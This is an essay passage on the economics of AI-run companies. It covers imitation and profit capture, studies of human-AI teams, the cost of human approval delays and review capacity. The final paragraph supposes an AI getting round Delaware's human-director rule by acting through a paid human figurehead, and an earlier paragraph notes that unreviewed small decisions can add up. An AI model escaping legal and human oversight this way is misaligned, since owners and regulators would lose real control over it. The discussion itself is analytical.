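Imitation is one reason profits fall. Edwin Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American companies and found that rivals typically learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. They learned from employees who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers who talked, and from engineers who took products apart. A company can pay its most knowledgeable people enough to stay, but then they receive part of the profit, as star baseball players do.

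Competition also passes much of the benefit to customers. When a rival copies a cheaper way of making something, both companies have to cut their prices. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that in the second half of the twentieth century, American innovators kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations. A company that makes a better decision usually keeps only a small part of the value it creates.

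Imitation can be slower than Mansfield's survey suggests. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged for consultants to improve the management of Indian textile plants, which raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left. Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study, although they were not secret.

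An AI-run company might do better on both counts. Its manager wouldn't resign, and it could introduce a useful practice at every branch on the same day. It might also keep its methods secret, since no employee could take them to a rival. But if it rents its AI from a supplier, competitors can rent the same model, and the supplier can raise the price. To keep its advantage, the company would need something others couldn't buy, such as private data or a much better model of its own.

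### People with AI, or AI alone

In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess engines regularly beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since much stronger engines appeared, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. Human help can therefore be useful in an activity for years and then stop being useful.

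Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People apparently overruled the AI's good advice about as readily as its bad advice. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

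A human chief executive with AI advisers should keep up with an AI acting alone as long as the human knows something useful that the AI doesn't, or can tell when the AI is wrong. Once neither is true, the human can keep up only by accepting nearly everything the AI recommends. One commenter saw this as a dilemma for Barak and Edelman, because a human who really makes the decisions limits how much information the company can use, while one who approves whatever the AI proposes has already handed over control.

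Human approval also takes time, and how much value the delay loses depends on how quickly the opportunity disappears. Suppose approval takes four hours and the value of acting halves over some fixed period.

| Time for an opportunity to lose half its value | Value left after four hours |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | almost nothing |
| 1 hour | 6% |
| 1 day | 89% |
| 1 month | 99.6% |

A market maker such as Virtu couldn't have a person approve each trade, but the owner of a vending machine could approve price changes once a day and lose very little. Most large business decisions, such as where to build a factory, are more like pricing a vending machine, in that waiting for approval does little harm. Delay does more harm when many small decisions depend on one another, because each has to wait for the one before.

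An AI that makes one decision a minute, day and night, makes 10,080 a week. A person who spends five minutes on each can review 480 in a 40-hour week, so approving all of them takes 21 people. If only one decision in 20 needs approval, the total falls to 504, slightly more than one person can review. Companies already work this way, letting junior staff make small purchases while managers approve large ones. But many small decisions, each too minor to review, could add up to something the manager would have refused.

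People are trusted more than AIs, which may make up for some of their lost speed. Barak expects even a well-designed AI to face prejudice, so it might have to be twice as good as a human to get the same position. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires directors to be human. An AI could get round this by working through a human director, as Kosoy suggested, and plenty of people might accept the job for the money. The director could legally dismiss the AI, but might have little reason to do so while the company was making a profit.
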